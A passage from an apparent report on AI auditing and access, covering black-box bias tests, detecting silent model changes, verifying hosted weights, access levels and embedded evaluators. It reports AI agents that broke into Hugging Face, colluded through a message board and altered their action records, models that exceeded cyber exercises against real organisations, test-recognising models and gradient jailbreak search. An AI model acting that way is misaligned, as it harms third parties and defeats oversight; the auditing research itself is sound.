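An auditor needs about 306 pairs, or 612 queries, to detect a 5-point gap when 10% of pairs get different answers. Using two separate groups would take 3,120 queries. Pairing helps only if the two copies usually get the same answer. If the model answered each copy independently at rates of 50% and 55%, half the pairs would get different answers, and the auditor would need about 1,560 pairs, or as many queries as with separate groups.

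Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the model has no bias. Cen and Alur warn that repeating an audit over time has the same effect. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold for each test, which takes more queries.

### The case for testing behaviour

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should always have at least black-box access, because other evidence doesn't show how the finished model behaves. Developers can train very different models on the same data by making different choices. An auditor who finds few women in the training data therefore has a reason to suspect bias but still has to test for it. The same is true of an auditor who sees only the training code or the architecture.

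Cen and Alur compare a black-box audit to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts. The same test works on any model that accepts the same inputs, and the developer doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. An auditor can also run the test before launch and try situations that haven't come up yet.

An AI system's answers during an audit may not reflect its normal behaviour. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models usually recognise an obvious bias test, and models may behave differently when they do. Providers can also treat an auditor's requests differently from other people's. Cen and Alur's claim that an AI system's answers are sure to reflect its normal behaviour, while human recruiters could act differently during an audit, therefore now looks too strong. They themselves list manipulation of audits as an open problem.

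They also accept that black-box access isn't always enough. An auditor who finds a gap in shortlisting rates still won't know what the developer intended or how to close the gap.

### Models that change without notice

An audit describes a model at the time of the test. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between versions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all the numbers in the original test were prime. A model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would therefore score much lower, even if it had never been able to recognise primes. OpenAI had labelled the versions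 as different, so the study showed how much an update can change a model's behaviour, but not that the company had changed a model secretly.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for unannounced changes. For more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each of which is one model at one provider. They asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nobody has changed the model, because servers process requests in different batches. The team therefore compared 24-hour averages and counted only jumps far outside an endpoint's usual variation.

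The team found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models that companies were hosting. It found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the team asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, though any of these could affect an audit. It costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $332 for repeatedly giving a model 100 algebra questions.

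*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes to a model from its text output alone. The team developed it because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned probabilities. The test relies on the temperature, *T*, which controls how random the output is. If a token has score *z*, its probability is proportional to exp(*z* / *T*). At a very low temperature, the model almost always outputs the token with the highest score, but two tokens tied for the highest score each appear half the time. Suppose *T* is 0.01 and a tiny change to the weights raises one of the tied scores by 0.05. The odds in favour of that token become exp(5), or about 148 to 1, so an answer that used to vary is now almost always the same. A prompt where one token scores well above the rest would not reveal the change, because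 the answer would be the same before and after.

To find prompts with such ties, the researchers send many short prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. The hosting company Together AI had publicly explained one of these changes in its changelog, which said that requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights would now go to a different model with 14 billion.

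Some changes in a model's behavior are accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. In the worst hour, 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong type of server. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the peak was 0.18%, so an auditor using Bedrock would probably not have noticed. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problem either, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company investigated after users complained.

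### Checking which model a host serves

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, and customers can't see how each one runs it. A host might store the weights at lower precision to save money, which can make the answers worse. It might also add a hidden statistical pattern that marks the text as AI-generated. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for such differences.

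The auditor sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers from each. The test then compares answers to the same prompt in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the two sources is

distance = (average matches within the trusted copy's answers) + (average matches within the host's answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two)

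If both sources run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. Suppose answers from the trusted copy match each other at 12 positions on average, answers from the host match each other at 14, and answers from different sources match at 9. The distance is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 9, or 8.

To find out whether chance could explain this, the auditor mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two groups and calculates the distance again, repeating this many times. The *p*-value is the share of random splits with a distance of at least 8. If it is very small, the host is probably running something different.

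With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across the alterations tried. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, even though the team allowed for two common levels of precision. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

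A different model isn't necessarily worse. On a programming test, the distance between models correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy. The method also needs a trusted copy, which outsiders don't have for a closed model, so they can only compare its current answers with its earlier ones.

A dishonest host might replace the model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test designed to detect this. According to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor takes one answer per prompt from the host and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then ranks the host's answer among them by probability. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. *DiFR* also describes a stricter check, in which the auditor uses the same random seed as the host and can therefore compare the output token by token.

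Hosts could also recognise a monitoring prompt such as "x" and always return a stored answer. Chauvin and colleagues also noticed that OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter in September 2025. This rule, whatever its purpose, makes one-token checks more expensive.

### Retired models and hidden probabilities

Providers eventually switch off old models, after which nobody can repeat the experiments that used them. Both versions of GPT-3.5 in the 2023 comparison are no longer available. Michaelov and colleagues recommend that researchers report the version and date of each test, so that readers at least know when not to expect the same result. Researchers can keep their own copy of an open-weight model.

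Released weights give researchers a fixed version only if they run the copy themselves or check the host. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that researchers without enough hardware can use a hosting company and still have a fixed version. There is reason to doubt this. Gao and colleagues found hosted open-weight models that differed from the published weights, and hosted open-weight models accounted for most of the suspected changes in the hourly monitoring.

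Auditors can measure less when an API withholds a model's token probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model understands the situation, researchers can compare the probabilities it gives to "leaves", which would work, and "water", which wouldn't. They may not be able to make this comparison from the model's most likely answer alone, because it might be neither word. Asking the model for the probabilities is unreliable, because the numbers it writes may not match the ones it uses to choose tokens.

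When an API doesn't return probabilities, an auditor can still answer some questions by sending more queries. If a model has a 0.1% chance of producing a book passage on each attempt, which is Cooper and colleagues' threshold for extraction, the auditor would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the passage at least once.

Providers have a commercial reason to withhold output probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues note that other researchers have used them to work out secret details of a model, including the size of its internal layers. Some APIs still provide the probabilities of the most likely tokens, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now retired, that let users look up the probability of any token they chose.

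### When the public uses a different version

A developer can submit one version of a model for testing and release another. In April 2025, Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model's high ranking on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ranked version was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, and the version people could download ranked far lower when LMArena tested it.

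The product can also differ from the model in the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a decline in its programming assistant to three changes in March and April 2026. Anthropic had reduced the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and told the model to keep its answers short. None of these changes affected the API, so an auditor testing Claude there would have missed the decline. Anthropic's usual tests also failed to detect the effect of the instruction to be brief, but a broader set later included one test on which the instruction lowered scores by 3%.

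Because a closed product combines a language model with other parts, an outsider can't tell which part produced a result. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. If two chatbots differ in how often they refuse medical questions, for example, the difference could come from their filters instead of their language models.

### Which research questions an API can support

Michaelov and colleagues sort research goals by the access they need.

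| Goal | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do something | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that someone can check, such as proofs | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if researchers can also separate each model from the product around it | Yes |
| Explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | Only if the provider also supplies information such as probabilities | Yes |
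| Explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings | No | Sometimes, though it may take the training data or code as well |

They know of no provider that meets even the first condition, guaranteed long-term access to a fixed version. They therefore conclude that closed models are generally unsuitable for the last four goals, and that researchers should use open-weight models when possible.

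They make an exception for research on the effects of products that people already use, including possible harms. Many bias audits are of this kind. If the employer's hosted tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men, those women lose interviews whether the cause is the model, a filter or a hidden instruction. An auditor can establish this bias through an API if the test uses the employer's product and settings. The result doesn't show that another product built on the same model has the same bias, or that the tool will still have it next month.

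### Terms of service and the "safe harbour" proposal

Some audits require prompts that a provider forbids, because an auditor can't find out whether a model will help with fraud without asking it to. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the leading companies' terms prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. They said other researchers responded by studying less sensitive problems, delaying publication or sharing their results only with close contacts. The evidence for these responses came from informal discussions among people in the field, so it doesn't show how common they were.

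Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who test a model in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws. They also proposed a technical safe harbour, which would protect these testers' accounts from suspension. Since criminals could also claim to be researchers, universities or non-profits could vet applicants, or companies could set up a proper appeals process for suspended accounts. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support in March 2024, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). At the time, none of the seven developers that Longpre and colleagues assessed offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's summary of their findings.

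In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) was still calling for both protections, and noted that companies could grant much of this in their own contracts without waiting for a law. That same month, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard agreement for AI research. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to make limited exceptions to their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues them. The agreement protects only people who test those organisations' systems.

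OpenAI has started paying outsiders for some of this work. Its safety bug bounty accepts reports of misuse and safety risks that aren't ordinary security flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or easily found information. For tests of dangerous biology, OpenAI selects applicants and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement, which can limit what they publish. Longpre and colleagues had objected to company-run access programmes because the company chooses who takes part.

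## What auditors gain from deeper access

Queries can show that an employer's screening tool rejects too many women, but they often can't show why. Access to the model's internal workings or the developer's records can reveal the cause and help the auditor find faults that ordinary queries would probably miss. Developers worry about leaks, and outsiders who get this access usually have to accept limits on what they publish.

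### Grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sorted audit methods by the access they require.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs only | Run test questions, try attacks written by hand or copied from other models |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Detect small differences behind identical answers |
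| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients | Search for attacks efficiently, study what the model represents, fine-tune it |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results | Trace a fault to its source, check the developer's own tests |

Suppose the screening model answers "yes" to two copies of an application that differ only in the name. A grey-box auditor might see that the probability of "yes" was 95% for one name and 60% for the other. An auditor who sees only the answers would have to send each copy many times to detect the difference.

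White-box access includes gradients, which show how much a small change in each of a set of numbers would raise or lower a result. Developers use them in training to adjust the weights. An auditor can use them to search for a string of text that makes the model break its rules. If the string has 20 tokens and the vocabulary has 100,000, there are about 2 million ways to swap one token, and a black-box auditor would need a query to test each. A white-box auditor can run the model once, work backwards to get the gradient *g* at each position, and estimate how a swap would change the penalty on the forbidden answer:

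change ≈ (*e*₂ − *e*₁) · *g*

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the lists of numbers that represent the old and new tokens. A negative result means the swap should make the forbidden answer more likely. The auditor tries the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from a search on an open model. Black-box auditors can therefore reuse some attacks, but they can't search the closed model itself this way.

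White-box methods can also provide evidence that a fault is absent, which is hard to get from queries because nobody can try every input. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to adjust its answers to that claim. Auditors can also use fine-tuning to reveal abilities that a model still has but refuses to use, because a small number of training examples can undo most of its safety training.

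An auditor can't learn from any of this why the developer built the model as it did. For the screening tool, an auditor with outside-the-box access might learn that the employer fine-tuned the model on its recruiters' past decisions, or that it had found the gap in its own tests before launch. Internal test results also help auditors concentrate on what the developer hasn't checked.

### Three levels of access for outside testers

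*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for testing whether a model could help with harms such as cyberattacks. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries with filters off, the model's full written reasoning, versions without refusal training | Fine-tuning on the tester's data, output probabilities, filter responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the tester defines |
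| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Methods of internal tests, settings for tools and sampling | Full test reports, breakdown of the training data, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | The largest jumps, or releases that depend on the results |

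Even Level 1 access gives a tester much more than a customer gets, including the chance to study the model without its filters. Charnock and colleagues call fine-tuning on custom data grey-box access, but Casper and colleagues call it white-box, so readers may not be able to tell from the label alone what a tester could do.

Charnock and colleagues thought leading companies could already offer Level 2. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Evaluators also often had little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, testers can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed.

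They also argued that one kind of access can't generally replace another. Even with the full training data, for example, an auditor would find it hard to use queries to discover a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. They allowed some exceptions, such as output probabilities, which let a tester reach the same precision with fewer samples.

### How much access helps in three kinds of audit

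Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured these trade-offs by training small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied how much of the audited model each probe could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and its number of weights, which they used as the measure of computing power.

**Estimating a fairness gap.** They trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data with five input numbers, one of which marked a person's group. To create a wide range of demographic parity gaps, they added a term to the training penalty:

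*α* × gap²

The experiment used eleven values of *α* from −0.8 to 0.8, with positive values discouraging a gap and negative values encouraging one. Each probe then estimated a classifier's gap from 4 to 100 queries. Access to internals reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points for the larger probes, and using a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points. The gap depends only on the classifier's outputs, so those outputs already contain the information an auditor needs.

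A dishonest vendor could falsify its response to a query about one applicant by returning the model's result for another. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they found the most similar input that got the opposite prediction with about the same confidence, and returned the model's response to that input instead. To detect this, the probe gave every response a suspicion score.

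They rated the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false response gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose two false responses score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The false response scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Probes given only the predictions stayed at about 0.5, however many queries they had, which makes sense because a false "yes" looks the same as an honest one. On average, the model's raw score added 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. This early layer probably keeps details of the input that later layers lose, so the probe can detect a mismatch with the query. The vendor in this experiment passed on the real internal numbers for the wrong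 input. A vendor who invented numbers to fit the query might be harder to catch, although Goyal and colleagues expect several layers to be harder to fake than one answer.

The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Users had asked the models whether statements were true, and a system prompt had told the models either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the system prompt. The table shows average AUROC. The first figure is derived from the team's reported gain of about 0.17 from extra transcripts.

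| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Adding one layer therefore helped slightly more than using thirty times as many transcripts. Each further layer raised the score by 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times as large raised it by at most 0.035. But probes that used only the reply's text scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so an auditor may need more access for some models than for others.

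The detectors were much less reliable on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind but 0.67 on new ones, such as denying knowledge of a harmful subject. When a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the scores for Llama and Mistral were close to chance. More training transcripts usually made the results on new lies slightly worse. The probes may have learned to recognise traces of the instruction to deceive, which would be absent when a model lies for another reason.

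These experiments are better evidence about which kind of resource matters than about how much of it an auditor needs, because the classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny compared with a language model and the lies in the third were mostly told on instruction. The fairness result does support Cen and Alur's argument about testing behaviour. An auditor measuring a hiring gap should probably ask for more queries before asking for the weights, but one who suspects the vendor of falsifying answers needs evidence beyond those answers.

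### Hidden objectives and models that recognise tests

Samuel Marks and colleagues tested auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. All three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered the aim, while the fourth team, which had only API access, did not.

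The result suggests that deeper access helps auditors, but only one team worked without it. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the game doesn't show which they needed. The fault in the game was also planted deliberately, and faults that arise by accident may leave different traces.

Access to internals matters more if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real conversations, recognises 90% of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. It will misbehave in only 0.5% of tests (10% × 5%). More queries will make the auditor's estimate more precise, but it will still be about a tenth of the real rate.

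Vohra and Ravikiran found that models usually identified an obvious bias test. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research was unsure whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception because it recognised the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk is low, but lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. An auditor with white-box access can look for signs of test recognition in the activations, or change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. But a detector for test recognition could fail on unfamiliar tests, as the lie detectors did on unfamiliar lies.

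### Government testers

Government institutes have had some of the deepest access. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety filters, details of known weaknesses, and the scores the filters gave particular requests. Testers can use these to look for gaps in a filter instead of guessing from refusals where the gaps are.

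AISI also tested Claude Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. It asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI publicly reported the incident in August 2026 and no longer gives models internet access as standard in these tests. Ordinary customers could not have run this test, because the safeguards would have been on. Testers who work without those safeguards need strong containment.

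### The investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, and had access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

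They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through a message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. An auditor sending queries to OpenAI's public API could not have discovered this. But access to the records didn't guarantee that they were accurate. The agents had found a way to make a record show a different command from the one they ran, and about 7% of the records the team evaluated had been altered this way, though only on a small scale.

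The researchers had to answer seven agreed questions, mostly about one week in July. The earlier incidents, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's planned fixes were out of scope. Goyal and colleagues add that the team could not query the main model involved. The three researchers also had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

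OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR says nothing important to the conclusions was missing except where the report notes it. OpenAI also responded to some criticisms during the work. When the team pointed out that the records were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a broader set.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free API credits. It acknowledged that its researchers knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

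### Evaluators inside the company

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims with different amounts of access. It had the least access for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In that version, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, was low.

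The reviewers thought the report's conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

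Since October 2026, METR has had much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team has "employee-like access" and that Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, desks and access to its internal tools. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

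Such evaluators can look for things that nobody thought to include in a report. Even preparing material for them can reveal problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude got into real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts for METR then noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

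The table compares the terms of METR's recent work.

| Subject | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's intrusion, August 2026 | Six days on site, selected records | Could redact any non-public information |
| Anthropic's misalignment risk, October 2026 | One internal report | Could veto or redact, did neither |
| AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Private report and extensive internal data | Could redact any non-public information, removed most of the key evidence |

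The last row comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could describe what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers can't check how it interpreted the redacted evidence. This matters because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

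METR was able to disagree with Anthropic despite the redactions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed a threshold the company had set as an early warning.

### Depth, independence and the right to publish

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research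 centre with some of them. A financial auditor with similar ties might have to withdraw from the audit.

Anthropic announced more detailed terms a month after Gyges wrote. Dmytro Syzov (2026), in an article for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, quotes the company as saying it can't veto publication. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms answer part of the objection, but METR still depends on Anthropic for access. The redaction right is also narrower than the one METR reported for its November assessment, which covered any non-public information.

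A black-box auditor, by contrast, needs only an account to repeat a name-swap test and can publish every prompt and result, but can't see what happened inside the company. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch when the METR arrangement began that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work.

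*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes ways to make deep access more trustworthy. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, observe a waiting period before moving to or from a company they audit, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, while the public might get a shortened one. The paper also grades audits on a four-step scale of assurance. At the top step, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper describes the top two steps as not yet feasible.

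METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An evaluator that can compare several companies depends less on any one of them, though all four had to agree to take part.

### Developers' objections and technical replies

Developers object that auditors could leak trade secrets or model weights. A tester who learns how to bypass a filter has information criminals would want. Records of real use can contain customers' private data. Charnock and colleagues add that arranging safe access takes staff time and can delay a release.

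Remote inspection would deal with some of these risks. The weights stay on the developer's computers, and the auditor sends a program that runs there and returns only permitted results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. The auditor could develop tests on a mock version of the model and data, then submit them to run on the real ones.

Designing such an interface is difficult because harmless-looking results can reveal the weights. One layer of a network multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W*. If the interface returned *Wx* for any *x* the auditor chose, then

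*x* = (1, 0, 0, …) would return the first column of *W*

and moving the 1 along would return the other columns one by one. For a layer with 10,000 inputs, 10,000 requests would be enough to copy the whole table. The developer therefore has to restrict some requests, and Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes about which.

Cryptography and special hardware may eventually help auditors check models without exposing confidential information. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer where the auditor's test and the developer's model can run together without either side seeing the other's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data or weights. Charnock and colleagues say these tools need to become more efficient for large models, and that current enclaves require everyone involved to be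 online at once.

Companies can now use simpler methods, such as having an auditor work in a guarded room on the developer's equipment, with an account that expires and a record of every file opened. Nuclear inspectors work on site, and financial auditors handle secrets under contracts and laws on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors are, because competitors regularly try to hire those employees. These precautions can make leaks less likely, but they don't determine how much the auditor may publish.

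### What developers tell the public

Most customers will never have an auditor's access, so they depend on what developers choose to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41 points. The 2024 average was 58, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers changed the criteria and the group of companies.

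IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Publishing weights did not guarantee a high score, since Meta got 31 and DeepSeek 32.

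## What changes when weights are released

Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the white-box access that auditors of closed models have to negotiate for. Researchers and businesses benefit from this, but so do people who want to misuse the model, and the developer can't reverse the release.

### What users gain and developers lose

The employer from the earlier example can download the model and run, study and fine-tune it without the developer seeing. If the licence allows, the employer can also publish the altered version. The developer can't filter the employer's requests, ban the employer or make it install a correction.

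People who have the weights can also cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. Most users don't need the skill to do this themselves because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one capable team can publish an altered copy for everyone else. Earlier researchers found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken refusals unintentionally, so a software firm that fine-tunes a model on its own code should test the model again afterward.

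*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to illustrate how developers lose control of a model when they release its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but existing copies would still work.

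A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights, but one who withholds them can still release them later. Waiting therefore leaves the developer more options but delays the benefits of release.

### Benefits for research and other uses

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares 258 papers that needed access to model weights with 137 that used closed models. Researchers using closed models almost always just sent prompts and studied the answers. Those with access to weights did much more, and many of their papers used a model in several ways.

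| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Possible through a closed model's API? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examining the model's internal workings | 27% | To a limited extent |
| Compressing the model | 27% | No |
| Other changes to the model | 16% | No |
| Further pretraining on large datasets | 8% | No |
| Combining models | 8% | No |
| Testing computer hardware | 1% | No |

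Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model, so their figures show that released weights allow a wider range of research, but not that open models lead to more research overall. In one of their examples, a team at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on chemistry data, and one of the fine-tuned models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. A downloaded copy of a model also stays the same, so other researchers can repeat an experiment.

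Users can also keep sensitive data on their own machines, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack on its systems. But they need enough hardware. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum for GLM-5.2's successor at 217 gigabytes and calls the hurdle brutal. An organisation that rents the hardware has to trust the company it rents from.

Released weights also let people adapt a model to a language that its developer neglected. Miller and colleagues describe researchers who further trained GPT-2 on Spanish text and Llama 2 on Chinese instructions. Both languages have far more digital text than Amharic does, so these examples are weak evidence about languages with little digital text.

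Having the weights doesn't reveal how the developer made them. None of the open models that Miller and colleagues studied came with its pretraining data, so outsiders can't check, for example, whether the developer removed dangerous material from it. According to Casper and O'Brien's team, developers often don't disclose how much they filtered their data, which makes it hard to compare safety methods.

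### Marginal risk

Almost any capable model can help someone do harm, so finding a harmful use doesn't settle whether a developer should release it. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow:

marginal risk = (expected harm with the release) − (expected harm without it)

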